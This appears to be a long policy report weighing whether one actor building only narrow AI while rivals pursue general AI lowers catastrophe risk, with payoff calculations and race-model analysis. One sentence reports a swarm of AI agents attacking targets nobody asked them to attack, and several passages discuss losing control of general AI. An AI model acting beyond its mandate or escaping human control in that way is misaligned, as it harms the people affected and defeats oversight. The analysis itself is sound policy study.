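# Holding back to narrow AI alone while rivals pursue general AI

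## What it means for one actor to build only narrow AI

Narrow AI systems do one bounded kind of work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. General AI systems can do most kinds of intellectual work, from writing software to planning an experiment. A state or company can decide to build only narrow systems while its competitors go on building general ones. AI policy researchers disagree about what an actor loses by making that decision and about whether it makes a catastrophe less likely.

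A country with the world's leading AI industry might ban by law the development of general systems on its territory but continue to fund software that finds tumours in scans, models that search for new antibiotics, and weather forecasting. If its main rival passes no such law, then some years later the first country may well have the better hospitals, but the rival may have what Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes this as a model that outdoes Nobel prize winners in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

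A country practices one-sided restraint when it builds only narrow AI without an agreement that binds its rivals to do the same. In this report, that country is the restraining actor, and a rival is any state or firm that continues to pursue general AI. No leading AI power has yet chosen one-sided restraint.

### Where narrow ends and general begins

Narrow AI means a system built for one domain and unable to act competently outside it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, is a standard example. General AI means a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work, including work that nobody designed it specifically to do.

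The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, a book-length essay against building smarter-than-human AI, draws the same distinction in terms of predictability. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will never do anything except play chess, and in that respect it resembles ordinary software. With a general system, the range of behaviour is uncertain too. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model picked up many abilities that its trainers had not predicted or intended. Aguirre uses this example to answer people who call language models narrow because their only task is predicting words. He argues that predicting text well takes so many different abilities that a model trained to do it becomes surprisingly general.

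The harder cases come from fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished model further on material from one field. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a general language model on clinical notes and medical journals, adds a filter that blocks questions on other subjects, and sells the result to hospitals as a diagnostic assistant. The product is marketed as specialised, but the underlying model could write code and make plans before the fine-tuning, and it keeps much of that ability afterwards. Anyone who removes the filter has a general system again. The assistant therefore counts as general AI, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on how it is sold. A ban based on labels would be easy to evade. Firms would also still need a general model to fine-tune, and under a domestic ban that model would have to come from abroad.

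Under the strict reading, the country loses the diagnostic assistant and has to train medical systems from scratch on medical data. How much this hurts depends on the task. Aguirre thinks engineers could probably construct a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task and train a narrow system to beat people at it. That depends heavily on the task being well-defined. Tumour detection can be scored because a scan either shows a tumour or it doesn't, but nobody has a clean score for a sound legal strategy or a promising research question.

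Aguirre sees the danger in the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, rather than in generality alone. He thinks companies should not build systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts. He would allow what he calls tool AI, which can include general-purpose models of roughly human competence so long as people have guaranteed control of them. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that sets out his alternative, he wants many other forms of AI to go ahead once the most dangerous kind is ruled out. He already classes ChatGPT and Claude as general-purpose, so a strict narrow-only law would withdraw many existing products that his limits would leave on sale.

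### Four policies that people confuse

Under a narrow-only policy, an actor stops developing general AI, with no end date and regardless of what rivals do. Its staff, money and computing centres go to specialised work or elsewhere. If the actor later changes its mind, it has to rebuild its capacity to develop general AI.

A pause is milder than a narrow-only policy. The actor stops developing general AI for a time but expects to resume, so it keeps its researchers, chips and half-finished models. The best-known proposal is the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause sets the actor back by roughly the time it lasts, plus whatever rivals learn meanwhile. Evidence about pauses will therefore tend to understate how far a narrow-only policy would set an actor back.

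Delaying a model's release does not restrict its development. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed mandatory third-party tests for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten those dangers, and the government could block deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A developer whose model failed could still study and improve it, which a narrow-only law would forbid, and its rivals would gain far less ground than under such a law.

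Under a mutual agreement, each side holds back because the other does. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes agreements that only halt further progress, which he calls red-lighting, from those that also approve new steps once they are safe enough, which he calls green-lighting. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, finds difficulties in both. Inspectors can track large stocks of chips much more easily than research on algorithms, so as algorithms improve, any hardware that escapes the agreement becomes more dangerous. Joint approval of new steps may require rival states to share the algorithms they most want to keep secret. One-sided restraint requires nothing of rivals, so it avoids these verification problems but also secures nothing from them in return.

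Amodei (2026) made a newer proposal that fits none of these descriptions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued in September that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. He said this does not mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordinated limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed itself to the evaluators, which binds it to inspection but leaves it free to build general AI.

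### Tegmark's case for abstaining without a treaty

In 2024 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, argued that the United States and China would each forbid general AI at home for selfish reasons.

1. Developers will probably be able to build general AI before anyone knows how to control it.
2. Uncontrolled general AI would strip every government of power, including the one that let it be built. The contest is therefore a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes.
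3. A government that understands this will forbid general AI on its own territory, just as governments adopted safety standards for drugs and aircraft without doing so as a favour to other nations.
4. Abstaining costs little, because tool AI can deliver almost everything that people currently want from the technology. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals.

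Once both powers have such laws, Tegmark expects them to harmonise their standards and press other countries to follow, so that companies cannot avoid the rules by moving to places with weak governments. The standards would be numerical. Regulators already require a jet engine's failure rate to stay below 0.0001% per hour, and the developer of a general system would have to offer the same type of guarantee before building it, not just before selling it. If a developer produced that guarantee, general AI would become lawful, and a general system that people could provably control would count as a tool. Tegmark therefore proposes an indefinite halt with an exit condition. This is looser than a narrow-only policy, though in practice it would forbid much the same things until someone solved the control problem.

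One reader of the essay asked Tegmark what the United States should do if compelling evidence showed that China was racing for general AI and would not cooperate. He replied that it was a mistake to think either country would abstain only because of an agreement, since letting a domestic company build something uncontrollable serves neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party. He said their leaders had not acted on this because they had not yet understood the payoffs, and he blamed a disinformation campaign like those that once protected tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

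This dismisses the hypothetical without answering it. China's leaders might race anyway, through error or because they judge the odds differently. If general AI would ruin both countries whichever one built it, an America that abstained while China finished would be ruined too, and would have gained only whatever delay its absence caused. The self-interested case for abstaining alone therefore depends on the chance that China slows down or changes course. Tegmark assumed that China would do so, but did not argue for it separately.

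Other readers doubted that governments would have an incentive to abstain. A government could impose strict standards on consumer products while its military built general AI in secret. A government that thought it could contain a dangerous system in a laboratory might want one to study, and more alarming warnings might lead it to spend more. Both objections seem to me strong only in part, because they count against the idea that fear of general AI leads straight to abstention but not against the claim that abstention would be wise.

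*(Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "Both objections count against the idea that fear of general AI leads straight to abstention, and leave untouched the claim that abstention would be wise.")*

Critics also objected to the definition of tool AI. If a tool is controllable by definition, they said, the proposal amounts to "build AI safely". Showing control is easy for AlphaFold and much harder for an assistant that manages someone's daily affairs. Tegmark answered that the company bears the burden of proof, and that an assistant without a quantitative guarantee would stay off the market. This is coherent as regulation, but it means that an actor gives up more by abstaining from general AI. If language models fall outside tool AI, it is hard to believe that general AI adds little beyond it.

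China's conduct so far does not support Tegmark's prediction. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* (September 2026), the commentator Richard Hanania asked why a state so willing to suppress potential harms by force was not already trying to slow AI research. Tegmark could reply that China's leaders still misread the payoffs. He may be right, but a theory is difficult to test if every failure to abstain counts as a misunderstanding.

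Aguirre relies less on each state acting alone. He would start with domestic oversight and legal liability, then cap the computing power developers may use and enforce the cap through the few companies that make specialised chips. In the closing chapter of Keep the Future Human, he accepts that limits need international cooperation, "but less than one might think".

### The entente view

Tegmark argued against a strategy that Amodei had named the "entente" in a 2024 essay. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep adversaries from getting the hardware. It would turn the resulting lead into military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined.

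The central premise of the case against holding back is that rivals will not stop. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that if all companies in democratic countries halted or slowed, authoritarian countries would keep going, and "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop". He also holds that an authoritarian lead could end in the subjugation of democracies. After the 2025 Paris AI summit, his company, Anthropic, listed the need for democracies to keep the lead among the subjects for the next summit.

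Amodei and Tegmark disagree about how likely people are to keep control of general AI. Amodei regards AI systems that turn against people as a real risk, but rejects the view that first principles make this inevitable or even probable. Much of the dispute over China is about this question, because a lead in general AI is worth nothing to the leader if control is likely to fail, whereas abstaining gives the advantage to whoever continues if control is likely to succeed.

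The entente view leaves some room for caution, because export controls on chips would hold autocracies back for a few years and democracies could spend that time building more carefully. By September Amodei wanted to use more of that time. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but now he wrote that companies must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He still made slowing conditional on democracies keeping their lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he accepts that slowing too much could let China close the gap, while President Trump opposes slowing because, he says, "whoever wins AI wins".

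Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI grows powerful enough to outweigh those factors, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

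### What the evidence has to settle

Neither argument fully covers the country in the opening example. Tegmark expects the country's rival to abstain too. Amodei considers a democracy that stops, but does not work out how much a country with excellent specialised systems could hold on to. Whether the country chose well depends on three questions.

A country that builds only narrow AI gives up military, economic and bargaining power relative to a rival that has general AI. Specialised weapons, medicines and industrial systems might make up part of this loss, and the loss is smaller if the country can return to general AI quickly.

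If a country builds only narrow AI, its own laboratories can no longer cause a catastrophe with general AI. But researchers, investors and customers may move to the rival, and a less careful developer may take the lead. The total risk of catastrophe would then fall by less than the country's own laboratories had contributed, or even rise.

Rivals might see the withdrawal as a chance to slow down and spend more on safety, as a warning to heed, or as an opening to exploit. A firm's competitors may react differently from a state's, and an announcement that rivals cannot verify may not change their behavior at all.

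## A calculation of what is given up and whether risk falls

Suppose that actors A and B are both developing general AI, and A is deciding whether to withdraw and build only narrow systems. Whether the total risk of catastrophe falls depends on five numbers:

- w, the chance that A reaches general AI before B if both continue
- pA, the chance that A's project causes a catastrophe if A gets there first
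- pB, the same chance for B's project
- h, the chance that B still builds general AI after A withdraws
- p′, the chance that B's project then causes a catastrophe

If both continue, the total risk is each project's risk multiplied by its chance of finishing first. If A withdraws, only B's project remains. Restraint therefore lowers total risk only if:

h × p′ < w × pA + (1 − w) × pB

Suppose A is somewhat ahead of B and more careful, with w = 0.6, pA = 0.10 and pB = 0.20. All the numbers here are illustrative. For comparison, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on moratoriums, uses a 15% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The risk from racing is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14.

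If B carries on exactly as before, then h = 1 and p′ = 0.20. A's withdrawal then raises the total risk from 0.14 to 0.20, because B, the more dangerous developer, is now sure to finish first.

But B may react to having nobody close behind. It might feel less hurried and spend more on safety, or it might lose interest in the project. If h = 0.7 and p′ = 0.12, the total risk falls to 0.084, 40% below the risk from racing. The extra care lowers the risk more than the chance that B gives up does. If h fell to 0.7 but B took no extra care, the risk would be 0.14, the same as from racing. If B were certain to build but took the extra care, the risk would be 0.12.

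### The price to the actor that withdraws

A also cares about where it finishes, so we assign it a payoff of 1 for a safe first place, 0.4 for a safe second place, 0.6 if nobody builds general AI, and −C for a catastrophe.

If A races, it has a 0.54 chance of a safe first place and a 0.32 chance of a safe second place, so its expected payoff is 0.668 − 0.14C. If it withdraws and B reacts as above, A has a 0.616 chance of a safe second place and a 0.3 chance that nobody builds, so its expected payoff is about 0.426 − 0.084C. Withdrawing lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.056 but also lowers the rest of A's expected payoff by 0.242, so it is worthwhile only if C exceeds about 4.3. At that threshold, the fall from a world without general AI to a catastrophe is about 12 times as large as the rise from that world to a safe first place. Anyone who takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction will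 probably put that ratio much higher.

Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| Change to the example | Risk if both race | Risk if A withdraws | Restraint pays A if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.084 | 4.3 |
| B takes no extra care (p′ = 0.20) | 0.14 | 0.14 | No value is enough |
| B is certain to build (h = 1) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 15.8 |
| A's own project is safer (pA = 0.05) | 0.11 | 0.084 | 10.4 |
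| A has a bigger lead (w = 0.8) | 0.12 | 0.084 | 9.9 |
| A safe second place is worth 0 | 0.14 | 0.084 | 6.4 |
| A safe second place is worth −1 | 0.14 | 0.084 | 11.7 |

The result depends most on p′, because the whole benefit disappears if B is as careless as before. The table also implies that A's withdrawal does less good if A is safer or further ahead, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that the most responsible developer will step back.

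Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe need not deter racing. If both players suffer the loss whoever causes it, it lowers the payoffs from waiting and going ahead equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. In the example, this happens when B takes no extra care, since the risk is then 0.14 either way and C makes no difference. Tan models a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to accelerate and the loser gets almost nothing. The result is a serious problem for restraint against an unresponsive rival, but it doesn't apply where withdrawal changes the total risk.

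A government might also think that coming second is as bad as a catastrophe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds such a system, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, it will build. In the example with A and B, if A views second place this way, it faces ruin unless it safely comes first or nobody builds general AI. Its chance of ruin is then 46% if it races and 70% if it withdraws, so no value of C could favour restraint unless h fell below 0.46.

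People have disagreed about this ranking before. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the worry that officials might make the opposite choice and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed unacceptable.

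### Whether the danger ends with the first system

The calculation so far assumes that only the first general system can cause a catastrophe. That makes sense if a safe winner can stop or contain the loser's project. If it can't, B still finishes its own system, which carries its own risk of catastrophe.

If both projects run to completion and their risks are independent, the risk from racing is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. A's withdrawal lowers it to 0.20 even though B changes nothing. With the same payoffs, restraint is better for A once C exceeds about 2.8, which reverses the earlier conclusion about the unresponsive rival. These assumptions probably overstate the benefit of withdrawing, because B could learn from A's safety work if A finished first, but they matter at least as much as any of the five inputs.

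The simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) depend heavily on the same assumption. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the period of danger, and a 79% risk if the follower's own takeoff still happens. The paper also puts the risk at 80% when both countries race at full speed, 29% when the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, and 27% when both pause for that long. The 29% is weak evidence for a narrow-only policy, because the leader in that case still finishes first. Twelve months is the longest it can pause before the follower overtakes it, whereas a country that builds only narrow AI lets a rival reach general AI first.

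A decisive lead thus counts against restraint because it makes coming first more valuable and gives a careful winner the means to prevent a second, more dangerous project.

### How decisive a lead would be

The strongest claims come from people who expect AI to take over AI research. Each generation of systems would build the next one faster, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of some months could become a huge gap in ability. The leader would then use that gap to gain economic and military superiority. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects several such forecasts, including one by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. A more commercial argument is that early leaders secure capital and multibillion-dollar data centres that others struggle to match. *Mutually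 Assured Deregulation* (2025) replies that computing has become much more efficient, which makes it cheaper to follow.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first is enough. Imagine numbering AI systems by capability. A country with level 30 might dominate one with level 15 but not one with level 29, so the winner needs a large gap, and they give several reasons why a large gap would be hard to get:

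- Followers can catch up more cheaply than leaders can advance, partly by training on the leader's outputs.
- Spies can steal a finished model. On a five-level scale of security, in which the top level withstands the best-resourced states, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.
- A rival that expects to be dominated may sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.
- An intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely, and a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone.

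Supporters of the entente can answer that better security and chip export controls would protect the lead, and that rapid algorithmic progress might put the leader far ahead before followers could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for both possibilities and call none of their own points conclusive.

Their doubts also help a slow developer more than a country that has left the field. A slow developer that steals a model has engineers who can run and improve it, while a country that disbanded its general AI programme years ago may have neither the staff nor the legal authority to do so. That country could still attempt sabotage, but relying on it is dangerous.

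Their payoffs show the same limit. They begin with a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Mutual restraint gives each side 3, a lone racer gets 4, a lone abstainer gets 0, and two racers get 2 each. They then cut the payoff for two racers to 1 because a race is dangerous, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because a decisive lead is doubtful. Racing no longer beats restraint when the rival holds back, but it is still better when the rival races, giving 1 rather than 0.

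Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race. They add that their payoffs don't account for the possibility that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. Their main answer is that no opponent is certain to race and that holding back makes an opponent less likely to do so, which makes the dispute about h again. By "racing" they mean development driven mainly by the wish to reach general AI first, so their argument permits cautious work on general AI and does not by itself support building only narrow systems.

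### What a winner would have won

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage. They argue that the race to build it is then self-defeating, because the winner would have to get past three dangers.

A great-power war could come before the system is finished. A rival that believes the system would give the leader a decisive advantage has reason to attack data centres and chip factories while it still can. If its spies can steal the research, it may prefer to keep pace that way, so better security for the leader could make an attack more tempting. One reply is that nuclear powers will not go to war over software that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, find such a war hard to imagine while superintelligence remains theoretical, though they think the risk would grow if an intelligence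 explosion were visibly under way. But this reply also weakens the entente side's case, because a rival that doesn't take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it is probably not racing to build it either.

The winner could also lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive advantage requires very fast improvement, which leaves little time to work out methods of control. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner argues that a healthy lead can be "cashed in" by slowing down at the critical moment to work on safety. This is probably the best argument against abstaining, because a country without a general AI programme has no lead to use. But it depends on who is in charge at that moment, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead that way.

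Even if the system stays under control, power could become concentrated at home. The few people directing it would have the same overwhelming advantage over fellow citizens that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner trusts American constitutional checks to prevent this, and the entente side adds that an authoritarian winner would start with fewer checks. Katzke and Futerman doubt that checks designed for human officials could bind anyone with that much power.

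The example already includes loss of control in pA, but it leaves out war and concentrated power. If those two dangers reduced the value of a safe first place from 1 to 0.7, A would do better to hold back once C exceeded 1.4, rather than 4.3. However, withdrawing doesn't remove the dangers if the rival continues, and Katzke and Futerman do not recommend withdrawing alone. In their model, both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each should build if the other does, so they propose an agreement with verification.

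In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do if it reached general AI a year or two before China, and China, now knowing that it can be done, started a crash programme. The United States could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, or license the technology to Beijing. It could also do nothing and enjoy very fast economic growth until China catches up. Gwern suspects that governments would pick something easy and temporary, and compares them with the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who kept going after it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious bomb programme, and whose success ensured that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too.

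Aschenbrenner's plan is to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that a great deal must go right for this to work: China must not attack first, Washington must then be able to intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses, and Washington must want a safety regime. The entente side also has a more modest answer, that even if the lead disappears after a year, the leader will have had that year to strengthen its defences, and ending up level is better than being behind throughout. But in giving this answer, the entente side gives up the claim that a careful winner can prevent the rival's dangerous project, and without that claim the calculation with two separate risks is the right one.

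### Defending a country without general AI

The harm of coming second depends partly on whether the country can still protect itself. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state could still deter invasion. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. General AI would change this only if it made possible a first strike that destroyed nearly all of a state's nuclear weapons, or an almost perfect defence against them.

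Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A disarming strike requires thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender can disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, choose its moves at random, and hide weapons at sea. Very little of this defence requires general AI, and specialised systems such as image recognition could help with some of it. He also expects better surveillance and targeting to favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground.

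Rendall and colleagues object that people are poor judges of what a superintelligence could do, and that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Some analysts worry that a superintelligence could find submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile shield. If they are right, specialised defences might fail in ways nobody had planned for.

Cyberattack is a more immediate weakness. Fearon says that AI cyber capability held by only one side could greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a while, by disabling the defender's communications and sensors. Narrow AI can watch a network for unusual traffic, but finding and repairing flaws in every kind of military software is much harder with narrow tools, because a system that can read, write and reason about arbitrary code is already close to general. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that few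 cyberattacks have had much effect even in wars involving leading cyber powers, but those attackers did not have general AI.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that several superhuman narrow systems might match the economic benefits of general AI. If so, a nuclear-armed country that built them might value a safe second place at 0.6 rather than 0.4, and restraint would be its better choice once C exceeded about 3.3. Nuclear deterrence would still do little to help it bargain over trade, or over territory it would not risk a nuclear war to keep. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally could also face coercion over its vital interests. If that made a safe second place worth −1, C would have to exceed 11.7 for restraint to be the better choice.

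## Models in which teams choose speed or safety once

The result in the example with A and B depended most on p′, the chance that B's project causes a catastrophe after A has withdrawn. That calculation assumed a value for p′. Race models are meant to derive it from the incentives of the developers, who want to win but also to avoid a disaster. In the simplest models, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed.

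*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best known of these models. It was first an Oxford technical report and became a journal article in 2016.

### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first general AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities because those teams never finish.

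A team gets 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The government in Katzke and Futerman's example, which considered Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, would have e = 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and has chosen safety s. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below s − Δ. It then has two options:

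- Overtaking gives it a success worth 1 with probability s − Δ, so its expected payoff is s − Δ.
- Letting the leader win gives it 1 − e with probability s, so its expected payoff is (1 − e)s.

Overtaking is not worthwhile if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/e, or zero if the lead Δ is at least e.

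This matches the paper's result. Armstrong and colleagues then draw the capabilities of n teams at random between 0 and μ, and find an average risk of 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. The average gap between the best and second-best of n such draws is μ/(n + 1), and substituting this for Δ gives the same expression.

A large μ means skill matters more than haste. If μ is close to zero, teams are nearly equal in skill, cutting corners decides the race, and nobody takes precautions.

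Enmity (e) matters just as much. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses safety of only 0.1 if e = 1, but complete safety if e = 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study firms' promises to share extraordinary profits. If the winner had to share them, coming second would be less bad, which amounts to a lower e.

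### What happens when the leader leaves

The risk depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, not on how capable the leader is. If the leader withdraws, the runner-up becomes the leader, and the risk then depends on its margin over the third team. The table gives the risk for two races with e = 0.5. The last column gives the average over all races among three teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

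| Who leaves | Capabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | Capabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | Average over random races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| The leader | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| The runner-up | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| The third team | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

In the first race, the leader has a margin of 0.1 and chooses safety of 0.2. After it leaves, the new leader is 0.4 ahead and chooses safety of 0.8, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.2. In the second race, the original leader has a margin of 0.3. Its departure leaves two teams only 0.1 apart, and the risk rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's withdrawal lowers the risk if the new leader has a wider margin than the original leader had, and raises it if the margin is narrower.

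On average over random races, the leader's exit doesn't change the risk. The gap between first and second place has the same distribution as the gap between second and third, so the exit is as likely to help as to harm. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race with fewer teams is safer under full information, and their formula gives a risk of 0.42 for two teams and 0.53 for three. But that comparison removes a team at random, and the whole improvement comes from cases in which the runner-up drops out, which always widens the leader's margin. The finding therefore doesn't show that the leader should withdraw.

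If the United States were slightly ahead of China and China were far ahead of everyone else, an American withdrawal would resemble the first race. The withdrawal of a company with a large lead over closely matched competitors would resemble the second. The table also holds capabilities fixed, whereas a company that closes its general AI programme may lose its researchers to rivals. The new leader's margin would widen if they all joined it, which lowers the risk in the model, and would shrink if they joined the team behind it.

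The leader would prefer to leave the first race, where it expects a payoff of 0.4 if it leaves and 0.2 if it stays, because it values a safe second place more than a dangerous victory. It would prefer to stay in the second race, where it expects 0.6 if it stays and 0.1 if it leaves. If enmity (e) were above 0.75 in the first race, the leader would prefer to keep racing even though leaving would still make a disaster much less likely.

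### Two teams, and danger that does not come from haste

If there are only two teams and the leader exits, no one can overtake the remaining team. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a team on its own, but in their model its expected payoff would be s, so it would choose s = 1 and the risk would fall to zero.

This happens however reckless or incompetent the survivor is, which is hard to believe. It follows from the assumption that disasters come only from skipping precautions to save time. In the terms of the earlier calculation, p′ is zero in the model whenever A has a single rival. But if nobody knows how to control general AI, the first step in Tegmark's argument, a developer with unlimited time could still lose control of it. A lone developer may also hurry for reasons unrelated to a race, such as investors who want their money back or a leader who wants results before leaving office.

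Adding a risk that no precaution removes can reverse the result. Suppose the leader has capability 0.9, its only rival has 0.5, and e = 0.5. In the original model, the risk is 0.2 if both race and zero if the leader leaves. Now suppose that even with every precaution, a project fails 10% of the time if the leader runs it and 40% of the time if the rival does. The rival has less to gain from winning, because its own system would probably be worse, so the leader can take every precaution and still win. The risk is now 0.10 if both race and 0.40 if the leader leaves.

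The model is therefore most useful for comparing races in which haste is the main danger. It is poorly suited to estimating what a country risks by leaving general AI to a particular rival, because that risk depends mostly on how competent and careful the rival would be without competitive pressure.

### Leaving the race and staying in it more carefully

The model gives different results for a developer that leaves the race and one that stays in it but takes more precautions.

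In the earlier race with capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the leader normally chooses safety of 0.2. It could instead publicly bind itself to a higher level before the other teams decide. If it promises 0.25, the runner-up can profitably overtake it with safety just below 0.15, so the leader loses and the risk rises from 0.80 to about 0.85. If it promises 0.6, the runner-up still overtakes it but only needs to lower its safety to just under 0.5, so the risk falls to about 0.5. If it promises 0.9 or above, the leader is too slow to put any pressure on the runner-up, and the risk is 0.2, the same as if the leader had left the race.

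In this race, promising a little extra care is therefore worse than promising none, while promising a lot works about as well as withdrawing. The small promise does harm because the team that makes it loses first place without easing the pressure on the team that takes over. Modest caution is not always harmful, however. A leader with a wide enough margin already chooses complete safety and has nothing to promise.

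The benefits also depend on rivals believing that the leader has withdrawn before they choose their own safety levels. In the original equilibrium, the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.1, just low enough to keep the leader from slowing down. If the leader secretly drops out, the runner-up wins with that safety level and the risk is 0.9, higher than if both had raced. The same happens if the leader announces its withdrawal but its rivals suspect it of running a secret military project.

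Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe models of this type as static games with once-and-for-all decisions. Unlike in models with repeated moves, a rival cannot first watch whether the leader keeps its word, and the leader cannot reverse its choice if the rival speeds up.

### What teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. Surprisingly, they find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. Teams that discover they are almost level have more reason to gamble than teams that don't know how they compare.

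Public capabilities can also be safer than private ones. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private, because a team that sees its rivals' capabilities may learn that it is too far behind for racing to be worthwhile. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%.

Private information also changes the effect of the leader's exit. When capabilities are private, each team chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + e(n − 1), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, this is half its capability in a race of three and two thirds in a race of two. Suppose the leader leaves and the remaining teams learn nothing about each other from its exit. In the race with capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the risk falls from 0.55 to 0.47. With 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, it rises from 0.55 to 0.60. The risk moves in the same directions as before but by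 much less, because the remaining teams can't see how close they are. Both choose more safety when they have one fewer rival, but the winner is now less capable, and less capable teams choose less safety.

In all of these versions, the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Performance is still capability minus safety, but a lead in performance now only makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on a number m, called decisiveness. If m = 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance of winning if m = 10, and more than 99% if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier rule that the state with the higher performance is certain to win.

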